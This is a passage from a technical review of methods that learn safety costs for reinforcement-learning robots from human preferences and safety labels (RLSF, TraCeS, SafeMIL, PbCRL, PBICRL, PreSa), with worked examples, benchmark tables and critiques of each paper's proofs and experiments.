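| HalfCheetah velocity | 1,000 | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker2d velocity | 1,000 | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 1 | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 1 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | 1 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |

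Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF reached about 80% of the oracle's reward in 7 of 11 tasks. Two methods that imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones did much worse, even though they had labels for every trajectory. One had a violation rate of 35% on Point Circle. In three driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic), RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lag with the true cost.

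Goal, Push and the driving scenarios used one-step segments, so the network learned from a label on every step and there was no credit problem to solve. Chirra and colleagues needed step-by-step labels in Goal and Push because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly, and in driving because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. When they lengthened the segments in Point Goal, the overestimate grew and performance dropped significantly. The tasks where one label per episode worked have much simpler dangers, such as crossing a line or exceeding a speed. It remains unproven that one label per episode can be enough for a robot moving among people and furniture.

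Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a learned cost transfers to a different robot. They trained a cost on the Point robot, leaving out readings of the robot's own motion so that the cost depended only on its surroundings. They then used this cost to train the four-legged Doggo with no new labels, over three seeds. In Circle, Doggo's violation rate was 0.18% with the transferred cost and 0.63% with the true cost, and its reward was 2.00 and 2.69 respectively. In Goal, where the cost limit was 40, Doggo's cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when trained with the true cost, and its reward was 1.20, compared with 1.45. The transferred cost did about as well as the true one. But Doggo earned very little reward in Goal even with the true cost, while Point earned about 26, so the test doesn't show that the transferred cost could guide a robot that is good at the task.

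Because the learned cost is too high, a policy can also be more cautious than necessary. If we knew the size of the overestimate, we could raise the limit by that amount and keep the guarantee. Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant to the limit in Car Circle, where the overestimate was large, and larger constants gave better performance. But the guarantee no longer holds once the constant exceeds the overestimate, and measuring the overestimate requires the true cost. Labelling each step in a sample of runs would give an estimate, but long segments were meant to avoid that work.

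### Costs that depend on what came before

RLSF assumes that the limit is known and that one unsafe state makes a segment unsafe. People are often more tolerant. A driver may accept a few seconds outside the lane to avoid a pothole, but not half a minute. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) treats a run as acceptable until an unseen tally of bad behaviour passes an unseen tolerance, and as unacceptable from then on, whatever the robot does next. The method has to learn both the tally and the tolerance from the labels.

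A recurrent network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors up to that point is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. The cost of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its factor. For example, if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.94 at one step and then to 0.19 at the next, the factors are 0.99 and 0.20 and the costs are 0.01 and 1.60, so the second step gets nearly all of the cost. Because the network remembers the run, the same action can have a low cost early on and a high cost when the run is already close to unacceptable. RLSF's cost can't do this because it depends only on the current state and action.

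The designer chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, 90% by default, which sets the limit on the learned cumulative cost at −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A policy that meets this limit has a predicted acceptance rate of at least 90%, because the average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The limit is stricter than a direct requirement of 90% acceptance because it penalises occasional terrible runs more heavily. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs have a predicted probability of 0.99 of being acceptable and the other 5% have 0.01. The average probability is 0.94, which would meet the direct requirement, but the average cost is 0.24, more than twice the limit. All of this depends on the network's predictions being accurate.

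TraCeS trains directly on the product, which RLSF had to avoid. To keep training stable, it sums the logarithms of the factors and keeps each factor at or above about 0.0009. It also uses labels at intermediate points in a run. If a run was acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation must have happened between those steps.

In the main experiments, a script gave these labels every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in four shorter tasks, using a hidden cost limit of 25. Low and colleagues ran 12 simulated tasks with eight seeds each, starting from a network pretrained on an existing dataset. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks, using between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs. A simpler method that learns a cost and a threshold directly exceeded 25 in seven tasks. PPO-Lag, which was given the true cost, exceeded it in five but earned more reward than TraCeS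 in 11. Low and colleagues also reran RLSF on eight tasks with the limit-based labels. RLSF did better than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with more reward and a cost below 1, though it used more labelled runs on Walker2d (about 15,200 against 5,700).

Low and colleagues tried a much harder test on four tasks, with only a single label at the end of each run. The table compares the average costs with those from intermediate labels. The cost limit is 25.

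| Task | Intermediate labels, 1,000 runs | One final label, 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 6.2 |

With five times as many runs, a single label per run was enough on two of the four tasks. Intermediate labels need not be much more work, since a person could mark when a run became unacceptable and a program could fill in the rest. Marking that moment is probably a better use of a person's time than judging the run as a whole.

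On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, TraCeS had a cost of 18.0 with 1,000 labelled runs and no label noise, but 33.9 when 5% of the labels were wrong. This doesn't support Low and colleagues' description of the method as robust to moderate label noise, although Ant stayed under the cost limit even with 20% of the labels wrong. In a small test with human labels, a person judged whether the simulated HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labels per seed and three seeds, 20 of 30 final runs avoided a fall with TraCeS, compared with 15 of 30 with RLSF. That is too few runs to rank the methods, and a fall is much easier to judge than a risky manoeuvre.

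The learned cost tends to peak near the step where the hidden total passes 25, so the action that pushes it over this limit is assigned a much higher cost than earlier actions that were just as bad. Low and colleagues warn against treating the learned costs as the true costs.

### Spreading a stop signal backwards

RLSF and TraCeS both collect new labels as the policy changes. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed set of recordings in which a supervisor has stopped each unsafe run at its first violation. Each unsafe run then has a cost of 1 on its last step and 0 on every earlier step, including those that led to the violation.

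One method trains a network to predict, from the part of a run seen so far, whether the run will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction, which starts at 0. If the prediction goes 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 over a four-step run that ends in a stop, the first three steps cost 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. The last step costs 0.30 plus the remaining 0.10 between the prediction and 1, so the costs add up to 1.

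Because the step costs always add up to the original label, Gelo and colleagues can prove that the new costs permit the same policies and have the same best policy as the old ones, however poor the predictions. The proof doesn't cover discounting, which makes a cost count for more when it is moved to an earlier step. It also doesn't show that the costs are assigned to the right steps, since it would hold equally well if the whole cost were assigned to the first step of every unsafe run. That depends entirely on the network, and they acknowledge that it learns statistical associations and may flag risky situations without identifying the action that caused the harm.

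They tested the method on simulated highway driving and a simulated robot arm reaching around a hazard, using 5,000 recorded episodes for each task and a script that found the first unsafe step. They report that violation rates fell about fivefold. Reward was not significantly lower than that of a driving policy that ignored cost (p = 0.35), though a test on a handful of seeds would detect only a large loss. On the driving task, moving the stop signals by up to 15 steps or flipping the labels of 20% of the runs also hurt the method less than its rivals.

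### Learning from bags

Multiple-instance learning covers problems where one label applies to a whole group. The learner gets bags of instances, and a bag is positive if at least one instance in it is positive. For example, a bunch of keys opens a door if at least one key fits, and the learner has to work out which keys fit from a record of which bunches opened the door. RLSF's labelling rule has this form, with segments as the bags and steps as the instances.

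*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses the same idea but fills the bags with trajectories. It starts with a few non-preferred trajectories, which earn high reward but break the safety constraint, and a larger unlabelled set that mixes such trajectories with safe ones. A bag of K trajectories from the first set contains only unsafe ones. A bag of K from the unlabelled set contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, where α is the share of safe trajectories in that set. If 5% are safe, this probability is 34% for a bag of 8 and 99.9% for a bag of 128.

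A network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag of trajectories is their average cumulative cost. The Bradley–Terry model trains the network to score the non-preferred bag higher than the unlabelled one, which raises the cost of steps that are more common in the non-preferred bag. The proof that the scores follow this order assumes that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. The robot then learns by imitating the unlabelled trajectories, with much more weight on those with a low learned cost. In the paper's setting, a trajectory with a cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a cost of 3.

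Burnwal and colleagues used 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task, bags of 128 short pieces (5 or 10 steps each) and five seeds. They took the labels from the true cost in an existing dataset. Non-preferred trajectories were in the top quarter for cost and the good ones in the bottom quarter. In the Walker2d task, their average costs were 325 and 12, respectively. People would have to judge many runs between these extremes, and the experiments don't show how the method handles them.

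The reported safety score is a policy's excess cost, meaning its cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true reward and cost. Burnwal and colleagues claim a median performance on this measure 3.7 times better than the best competing method. SafeMIL did much better than its competitors on the three velocity tasks, with an excess cost of 0.86 on Ant against 25.7 for the next best, and somewhat better on Point Goal. On the other two of the six tasks it did worse than the best competitor. In Point Circle its excess cost was 39.2, against 4.8 for a method that compares single trajectories without bags. Larger bags made the Swimmer policy safer but made little difference in Point Goal, where bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better.

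## Why can a cost learned from comparisons understate danger?

RLSF mostly errs towards caution, but a cost learned from comparisons can understate danger even if it ranks every trajectory correctly and puts each one on the right side of the limit. Constrained training limits only the average cost, which a few very bad runs can dominate. If the learned cost underestimates how bad those runs are, a policy can appear to meet the limit when it doesn't.

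Suppose a policy produces three kinds of run equally often, with true cumulative costs of 0, 10 and 200, and the cost limit is 20. The average cost is 70, far over the limit. A network trained on comparisons and safety labels might score the runs −6, −2 and 2. These scores have the right order and the right signs, since only the third run is unsafe. But their average is −2, which is below the learned limit of 0, so training would accept this policy. It would reject the policy only if the third run scored above 8.

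The main aim of Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), which Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is to prevent this error.

### Long tails and symmetric scores

A cumulative cost can't fall below zero, but it can go very high. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each collision adds 1 to the cost, so a bad run can reach a cost in the hundreds. Collisions also tend to cluster, because a robot that has just hit an obstacle is still next to it. In their lay summary, Li and colleagues describe a minor collision setting off a chain reaction of failures. When they plotted the true costs of 5,000 sampled runs of the Goal task, the distribution had a long right tail that pulled the average above the limit.

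They say that a Bradley–Terry fit tends to give a symmetric distribution instead, but they don't derive this. A simple case shows why it is plausible. Each comparison pushes the worse run's score up and the better run's score down by the same amount, and the push weakens as the gap between them grows. The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when they are 5 apart. Training therefore does little to widen the gap beyond that, whether the true costs differ by 20 or by 200.

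Suppose that every run has its own score, starting at 0, and that a script compares each pair once and always picks the run with the lower true cost. The scores end up symmetric around 0, because the answers contain only the order of the runs, and the loss stays the same if that order and the signs of the scores are both reversed. Runs with true costs of 0, 10 and 200 might get −4, 0 and 4. The safety labels then move the zero point between the second and third runs, which gives scores like the −6, −2 and 2 above.

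A real network gives each step a cost, and the costs of a run's steps are added up, so a run with many bad steps can have a high total. But in Li and colleagues' plot for Goal, the costs from a plain Bradley–Terry fit were still roughly symmetric, and their average fell below the limit.

Li and colleagues trained robots with a Lagrangian method on the cost model from Safe RLHF, and the resulting policies went well over the true cost limits. On Goal, the average learned cost settled at 0.12, close to the learned limit of 0, while the true cost was 27.0 against a limit of 20. On Button, the learned cost was −0.5 and the true cost was 50.8 against a limit of 40. The Safe RLHF model's predictions on Button were 82% accurate and PbCRL's were 80%, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On Push, the learned cost was 1.6, so the policy did not quite meet even the learned limit, and part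 of its overshoot must have another cause.

### The dead zone

In the ordinary label loss, an unsafe run contributes −log σ(Ĉ(τ)), so a score a little above 0 is already enough to make the "unsafe" label more likely than not. PbCRL demands more of unsafe runs. Its loss for one label is

−[ε log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) + (1 − ε) log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ)]

where δ is a positive number and ε is again 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one. An unsafe run now has to score δ to reach the 50% that it used to reach at 0. Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and δ the dead zone. The safe half of the loss stays the same.

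For an unsafe run with score Ĉ, the gradient that pushes the score up during training has size 1 − σ(Ĉ − δ). At a score of 1, this is 0.27 without the dead zone (δ = 0) and 0.5 with δ = 1. At a score of 4, it is 0.018 without the dead zone and 0.047 with it. The dead zone makes the gradient larger at both scores, but the gradient still shrinks as the score rises.

The dead zone also moves some doubtful runs to the unsafe side of the boundary. If the network can't distinguish the runs in a group and half of them are unsafe, the ordinary loss gives the whole group a score of 0. With δ = 1, the same group gets 0.5, and a group gets 0 when only about 41% of its runs are unsafe.

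### What the proofs establish

Li and colleagues prove that the gradient for a single unsafe trajectory is always stronger with the dead zone than without it. The trajectory's score is therefore higher after every training step, provided that both versions start from the same score and use the same learning rate, which must be below 4, as any practical rate is. They also prove that if every unsafe trajectory scores higher, more of them lie above any given positive level, which they describe as a heavier right tail.

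The result does not show a long tail, since adding 1 to the score of every unsafe run would also satisfy it. The label loss alone does nearly this. An unsafe run that starts at 0 and trains for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 reaches a score of about 4.6 without the dead zone and 5.6 with δ = 1, and the difference approaches δ with more training. A run just over the limit and a run ten times over it have the same label, so the loss raises them to the same final score. In the example with scores of −6, −2 and 2, raising the third score by 1 would leave the average at −1.7, and training would still accept the policy.

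The proofs also treat each trajectory's score as a separate number that only its own label can change. In PbCRL, one network scores all trajectories, so raising the score of an unsafe run also changes the scores of safe runs that contain similar steps. Training on the labels of those safe runs counteracts the increase, and training on the comparisons changes the same parameters. The guarantee that each unsafe run scores higher therefore doesn't carry over to the network that Li and colleagues trained.

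Sharing may still help produce the tail. Suppose an unsafe run has 21 bad steps, and the network raises the run's total cost by 1 by adding about 0.05 to each step. The total for a run with 200 such steps then rises by about 9.5. The dead zone could lengthen the tail in this way, but this is a conjecture about how the network generalises, and the proofs don't cover it.

By a separate theorem, the whole algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the gradients are well behaved and the learning rates let the cost model adapt fastest. The theorem applies to the learned constraint, which could still be too lax.

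### Spreading the scores and spreading the labelling

PbCRL adds a term to the loss that rewards variety in the learned costs. If every run had the same learned cost, the policy would get no signal about which behaviour to change. The term is

−ζ × Var(Ĉ) / H

where Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the comparison labels (a measure of how unpredictable they are) and ζ is a small weight. Li and colleagues call it a signal-to-noise loss. When the order within each pair is random, each answer is equally likely and H is always close to 0.69, so in practice the term mostly rewards variance.

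The paper justifies the variance term with an upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient. The bound grows with the variance of the learned cost, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger or more useful gradient. Doubling every learned cost, for example, would quadruple the variance but leave a constraint with a limit of 0 unchanged. The experiments give better support. On Goal, the final return (the total reward per episode) was 23.4 with ζ = 0.001 and 20.7 without the term, while the final costs were almost the same, at 18.5 and 18.4. With ζ = 0.01, training became unstable and the return fell to 6.5. The term seems to improve reward and the speed of learning, while the dead zone keeps the final cost down.

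Li and colleagues split the labelling into two stages, allowing 20,000 queries per task and using 18,000 before policy training began. Each item in the dataset holds a pair of trajectories, the choice between them and a safety label for each. If each item is one query, and a person took 30 seconds to watch both trajectories and give the three answers, the first stage would take about 150 hours and the second about 17.

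The recordings for the first stage came from a PPO-Lag agent, which trains on the true cost. Such an agent would not be available in the situation PbCRL is meant for. The PPO-Lag agent's runs probably include many close to the limit, which are the most useful to label. Recordings of an unsafe or untrained robot might be less useful for training the cost model.

During the second stage, the policy trains on the learned cost, and the script periodically labels a small batch of new runs. Li and colleagues use this batch to update both the network and δ, which stays fixed (at 1, for example) in the first stage. They compare the share of runs labelled unsafe with the share that the network scores above 0. If 15 of 50 runs are labelled unsafe and the network scores only 10 above 0, the rates are 30% and 20%, so the network is understating risk and δ should rise.

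Li and colleagues write the update to δ as gradient descent on the squared difference between the two rates. But the predicted rate is a count of scores above 0, and δ doesn't appear in that count, so the formula as written has a gradient of zero and the code must use some approximation. Matching the rates also can't correct the length of the tail, because a run slightly over the limit and a disastrous one each count once.

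### Results with scripted answers

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. All the comparisons and labels came from a script that read the simulator's true cost and limit. Each cell shows the average return followed by the average true cost per episode.

| Task (cost limit) | Oracle | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
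| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, while plain Bradley–Terry's was over it on five. Bradley–Terry's overshoot was 20% to 35% on the three navigation tasks and at most 18% on the three velocity tasks. The smaller overshoot on the velocity tasks fits the chain-reaction account, since a robot that briefly goes too fast can slow down. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 for every task, plain Bradley–Terry exceeded it on all six. PbCRL exceeded it slightly on two, with costs of 20.3 on HalfCheetah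 and 20.7 on Push.

On average, PbCRL was 0.14 under the limit on Push, with a spread of 3.1 across seeds, and 2.5 under on Button, with a spread of 5.7. Because the spreads are larger than the margins, some of the individual policies probably broke the limit. PbCRL also earned less reward than plain Bradley–Terry on every task, and about a third less than the oracle on Push.

Li and colleagues also ran two highway scenarios, a blocked road and a lane change, with a cost limit of 0.1. They report that PbCRL stayed within the limit, plain Bradley–Terry went over it, and RLSF was too cautious. The benchmark-tracking website Wizwand lists figures for all four methods in *Autonomous Driving on Autonomous driving simulator Block* (2026) and *Autonomous Driving on Autonomous driving simulator Lane* (2026), and its PbCRL figures match the paper's.

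| Method | Blocked road: return | Blocked road: cost | Lane change: return | Lane change: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 39.1 | 0.05 | 51.6 | 0.01 |
| PbCRL | 36.4 | 0.07 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 38.5 | 0.12 | 51.5 | 0.14 |
| RLSF | 31.8 | 0.05 | 44.9 | 0.06 |

On the lane change, the oracle earned the same reward as PbCRL at an eighth of the cost, so a much safer policy was possible without losing reward. PbCRL's training did not favor such a policy once the learned cost was under the limit.

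Li and colleagues used answers from people only in a preliminary chatbot test, in which they fine-tuned a small language model on the Safe RLHF data. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses. PbCRL's responses won on harmlessness 82.1% of the time and Safe RLHF's 76.5%, although their average learned costs were nearly equal (−3.03 and −2.97).

### Is it the tail or the extra caution?

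The dead zone clearly makes policies safer. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues varied δ.

| δ | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Push: return | Push: cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 30.9 |

They choose δ = 1 and call δ = 2 over-conservative. But δ = 2 looks attractive for a physical robot, since on Goal it lowers the cost by another 11% and reduces return by only 4%.

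The PbCRL paper argues that the shape of the distribution explains the improvement, and supports this with the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true costs. This distance measures the least movement of runs' costs needed to turn one distribution into the other, with longer moves counting disproportionately more. On Goal it was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for plain Bradley–Terry and 68.1 for RLSF, and the ranking was the same on Push and Button. It was also smallest at δ = 1 in both tasks of the δ experiment. But the distance depends on the average and spread of the costs as well as the tail, so a method that only moved the average closer to the truth would also score better.

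The driving results suggest that the distance doesn't always explain safety. On the blocked road, the distance was nearly the same for PbCRL (5.9) and plain Bradley–Terry (6.0), yet their costs were on opposite sides of the limit. In that task, the dead zone may have worked simply by making the learned constraint stricter.

If a stricter constraint is all that is needed, one could keep the plain model and lower the limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal by training plain Bradley–Terry with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but they report a worse trade-off between reward and safety than PbCRL's. They also object that nobody could lower the limit directly on a real robot, because it exists only implicitly in people's labels. This objection is weaker, because a designer can still require the average learned cost to stay below some negative number, as Dai and colleagues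 did for their chatbot. Choosing δ also raises the same difficulty, because the experiments that favoured δ = 1 used the simulator's true cost to judge it.

Fresh labels also reduced PbCRL's cost. With only the 18,000 early queries, its cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. Adding the 2,000 later queries lowered these to 18.5 and 34.9, but returns also fell, from 24.8 to 23.4 on Goal and from 3.8 to 3.2 on Push. Even without the later queries, PbCRL was closer to the limit than plain Bradley–Terry.

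### Why RLSF looks so weak here

On Goal, RLSF earned a return of 5.8 in these experiments and 24.7 in Chirra and colleagues' own. The limit was 20 in these experiments and 40 in theirs, but the oracle still earned 23.5 with a limit of 20. On Push, both papers set the limit at 35, and RLSF earned 1.1 in these experiments and 2.7 in theirs.

The labels explain more of RLSF's poor results. In its own paper, RLSF had a label for every step on Goal and Push. Li and colleagues capped every method at 20,000 queries, and in their appendix they attribute RLSF's poor results to learning from labels on whole trajectories, which inflate its cost. On Goal, its policy had an average learned cost of 89.5 and a true cost of 8.2. RLSF also received the true limit of 20, so the policy appeared to be far over the limit. In that situation the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, and reward soon has almost no effect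 on training.

The velocity tasks support this explanation. Chirra and colleagues also used one label per episode on those tasks, and RLSF's return on HalfCheetah was 2,113 in their paper and 2,084 in Li and colleagues'. The comparison is therefore informative about learning from one label per episode, but PbCRL's large lead on the navigation tasks is weak evidence of how it would compare with RLSF when people can label short segments.

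### Wrong answers

Li and colleagues assume error-free answers, but an appendix tests the cost model with some preference labels wrong. On Goal, the distance from the true distribution rose from 16.8 to 24.5 with 5% noise and 36.8 with 10%. Without the dead zone, the model's distance was 38.9 even with correct answers, so 10% noise removed nearly all of the dead zone's benefit. With 30% noise the distance was 82.8, slightly worse than plain Bradley–Terry's 79.6. On the blocked road, the two methods were about equal at every noise level up to 10%.

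This test measured only the distance between distributions, not the true cost the resulting policies incurred. Ten per cent is also small compared with the disagreement between annotators in the BeaverTails chatbot data.

### Asking how much worse

PbCRL adds a margin but no new information about how bad the bad runs are. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask for that information. They object that the Bradley–Terry model can't express "how much more preferable" one recording is than another. In their example, a small grid has good squares, bad squares and slightly worse squares. Even when a person compares every pair among three paths, one of each kind, a standard fit doesn't recover that the good path is far better than the other two.

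Their method, PBICRL, asks a person to sort recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every recording in a better group then counts as preferred to every recording in a worse one. With 60 recordings in each of three groups, 180 sorting decisions yield 10,800 comparisons. The model for one comparison is

P(τᵢ preferred) = σ(β R̄ᵢ − m − β R̄ⱼ)

where R̄ is the average reward per step including penalties, β sets how strongly choices follow the rewards, and m is a margin for that pair of groups. Averaging per step keeps long recordings from dominating. The algebra is the same as in the dead zone, but here the margin separates two real recordings, and it can be larger between some groups than others.

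The person also says roughly how the gaps compare, for instance that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. Papadimitriou and Brown then try a set of candidate margins, infer the penalties for each, and keep the margins that reproduce this ratio.

PBICRL infers the penalties by starting from a random guess and changing it a little at a time. Each change either switches a feature on or off as a constraint or alters the size of its penalty. PBICRL always accepts a change that explains the rankings at least as well, and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. This doesn't require training a policy, but it does require a known task reward, which gives the penalties a unit.

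In a simulated navigation task, entering one region carried a penalty of 10 and entering another a penalty of 100. Without margins, PBICRL identified both regions as constraints, while an ordinary Bayesian preference method also put weight on features that weren't constraints. Adding the margins brought PBICRL's estimated penalties closer to the true values. Papadimitriou and Brown ran a similar test on a simulated robot arm. In two further simulations, PBICRL had to find how far forward a running robot could go before a penalty began. The true boundary was at position 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, and PBICRL's mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20. A method that learns from demonstrations alone had errors of 69.7 and 103.4, which correspond to placing the boundary near the robot's starting point. PBICRL also ran six to seven times faster.

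The recordings in these experiments came from trained policies, and no person sorted them. Papadimitriou and Brown assumed that the expert's ratios were roughly correct and didn't test what happens when someone says "four times worse" but the true ratio is forty. The method also produces a fixed penalty and no cost limit, so the penalty may not suit the next task.

PBICRL samples many possible penalties, so it could show how uncertain each one is, but it returns only the most probable set. If a penalty of 100 fit the rankings almost as well as a penalty of 30, a robot trained with 30 might take a shortcut that a robot trained with 100 would avoid. Papadimitriou and Brown suggest that future work could use the full range of plausible penalties to design policies that meet a safety criterion.

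## Can a safe policy be learned without a cost function?

The methods in the last two sections first fit a cost or a penalty to people's judgements and then train a policy on it. Gong and colleagues argue that it is better to skip the first stage. Their method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), trains the policy directly on the judgements, without a network that predicts cost.

### How training exploits a learned cost

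Constrained training favours behaviour with a low estimated cost, so it tends to find behaviour whose cost the cost model underestimates. Suppose a robot can cross a room by ten routes, each with a true cost of 20, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 15.4 on average. With a limit of 18, training would accept a route with that estimate, although its true cost of 20 breaks the limit.

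A second network that learns to predict the total future cost of each action can also underestimate that cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key cause of violations during constrained training, even in problems that have a safe solution.

Learned rewards with very low test error can still produce poor policies. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes cases where this happened, and adding comparisons of the newest policy's runs over 50 rounds did not fix it. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a toy example in which one step has a true reward of 2 and an estimated reward of 3. This error leads the policy to join pieces of two recorded trajectories into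 a worse, unrecorded path.

### Learning the task without a reward

PreSa learns the task with a method from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023). *Contrastive Preference Learning* starts from a flaw in the usual Bradley–Terry model. If a robot earns reward only on reaching a goal, two segments that both fall short have the same total reward of 0, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. But if one segment heads towards the goal and the other away from it, most people would prefer the first.

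Hejna and colleagues therefore score each action by its advantage, which measures how good it is compared with what the best policy would do in the same state. If the best policy is one that also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, the advantage has a simple form:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model, and leaving out discounting, gives

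P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(α Σ log π(a | s) over τ₁ − α Σ log π(a | s) over τ₂)

The formula contains a policy but no reward. Training adjusts the policy until the preferred segments are more probable under it than the rejected ones, which is ordinary supervised learning. This method also removes the problem of the missing constant on the task side, because action probabilities must add up to 1 and adding a constant to every score would change that total. It still doesn't show which actions are acceptable.

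Contrastive preference learning beat a method that first learns a reward on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, using scripted labels and with each segment appearing in only one comparison. With camera images as input, the two performed about equally well, but the contrastive method trained 1.6 times faster and used about a quarter of the parameters. Hejna and colleagues also tested both methods on four datasets for simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human answers each, and the contrastive method did better on three. Because there were so few answers, they first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label more pairs. This meant they still needed a learned model of human judgement, though it scored whole segments rather than single steps.

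### Adding the safety labels

PreSa works from a fixed set of recordings. For each pair of segments, a person says which did the task better and labels each one safe or unsafe.

Training begins with behaviour cloning, which means imitating the recordings, safe and unsafe alike. The result is a reference policy π_ref. A second policy π starts as a copy and then changes. The score of a segment is

u(τ) = β Σ log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − z

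The sum is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference to take the segment's actions. The constant β scales it, and z is the average of the scaled sums over all the segments. The agreement between the policy and a label is then

p(τ) = σ(y × u(τ))

where y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. Agreement is high when the policy has moved towards a safe segment or away from an unsafe one. The safety loss is a weighted average of 1 − p(τ).

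This loss takes its form from work on language models that draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In that theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point (here z), care less about each further step away from it, and mind losses more than gains. Gong and colleagues set separate weights for safe and unsafe segments to reflect this stronger aversion to losses. But they gave unsafe segments more total weight in only one group of tasks. In another, safe segments had twice the weight of unsafe ones.

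The second feature has an awkward consequence for safety. Cross-entropy loss corrects the network most when it makes a confident mistake, but this loss corrects it less as the score moves away from the reference point in either direction. An unsafe segment that the policy strongly favours, with a score of 6, gets about a hundredth of the correction it would get at a score of 0.

To combine safety with the task, Gong and colleagues turn the safety loss into a constraint. They define the feasible set as all policies whose agreement with every label is at least δ. (This δ has nothing to do with PbCRL's dead zone.) Training then minimises

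preference loss + ν × weighted average of (δ − p(τ))

where ν is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while agreement falls short of δ. The definition covers every segment, but the training objective covers only the average, so good agreement on most segments can make up for poor agreement on a few.

### A worked example

A delivery robot can either cut close past a person or go wide, and the reference policy does each half the time. An annotator compares one segment of each kind and prefers the close pass because it is faster, but labels it unsafe and the wide one safe. Suppose each segment has one step, α and β are 1, and x is the new policy's probability of cutting close.

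The preference loss is −log x, which on its own would push x towards 1, but the safety labels push x down. Agreement is the same for both segments, 1 / (1 + √(x / (1 − x))), and starts at 50%. Training raises the multiplier until agreement reaches δ, and the preference loss keeps x at the highest value that δ allows.

| δ | Chance of cutting close |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% |

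So δ sets how far the policy must move from the reference, not the share of safe behaviour, and the labels determine only the direction of that move.

Long segments make δ harder to interpret, because small changes in action probability at each step compound over the segment. With 64 steps, β = 1 and z near 0, an unsafe segment reaches an agreement of 0.95 once the policy is about 4.5% less likely than the reference to take each action in the segment. The whole segment is then 19 times less likely.

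Gong and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − q, the average agreement on the N training segments differs from the average over all segments from the same source by at most

2R + √(ln(2/q) / 2N)

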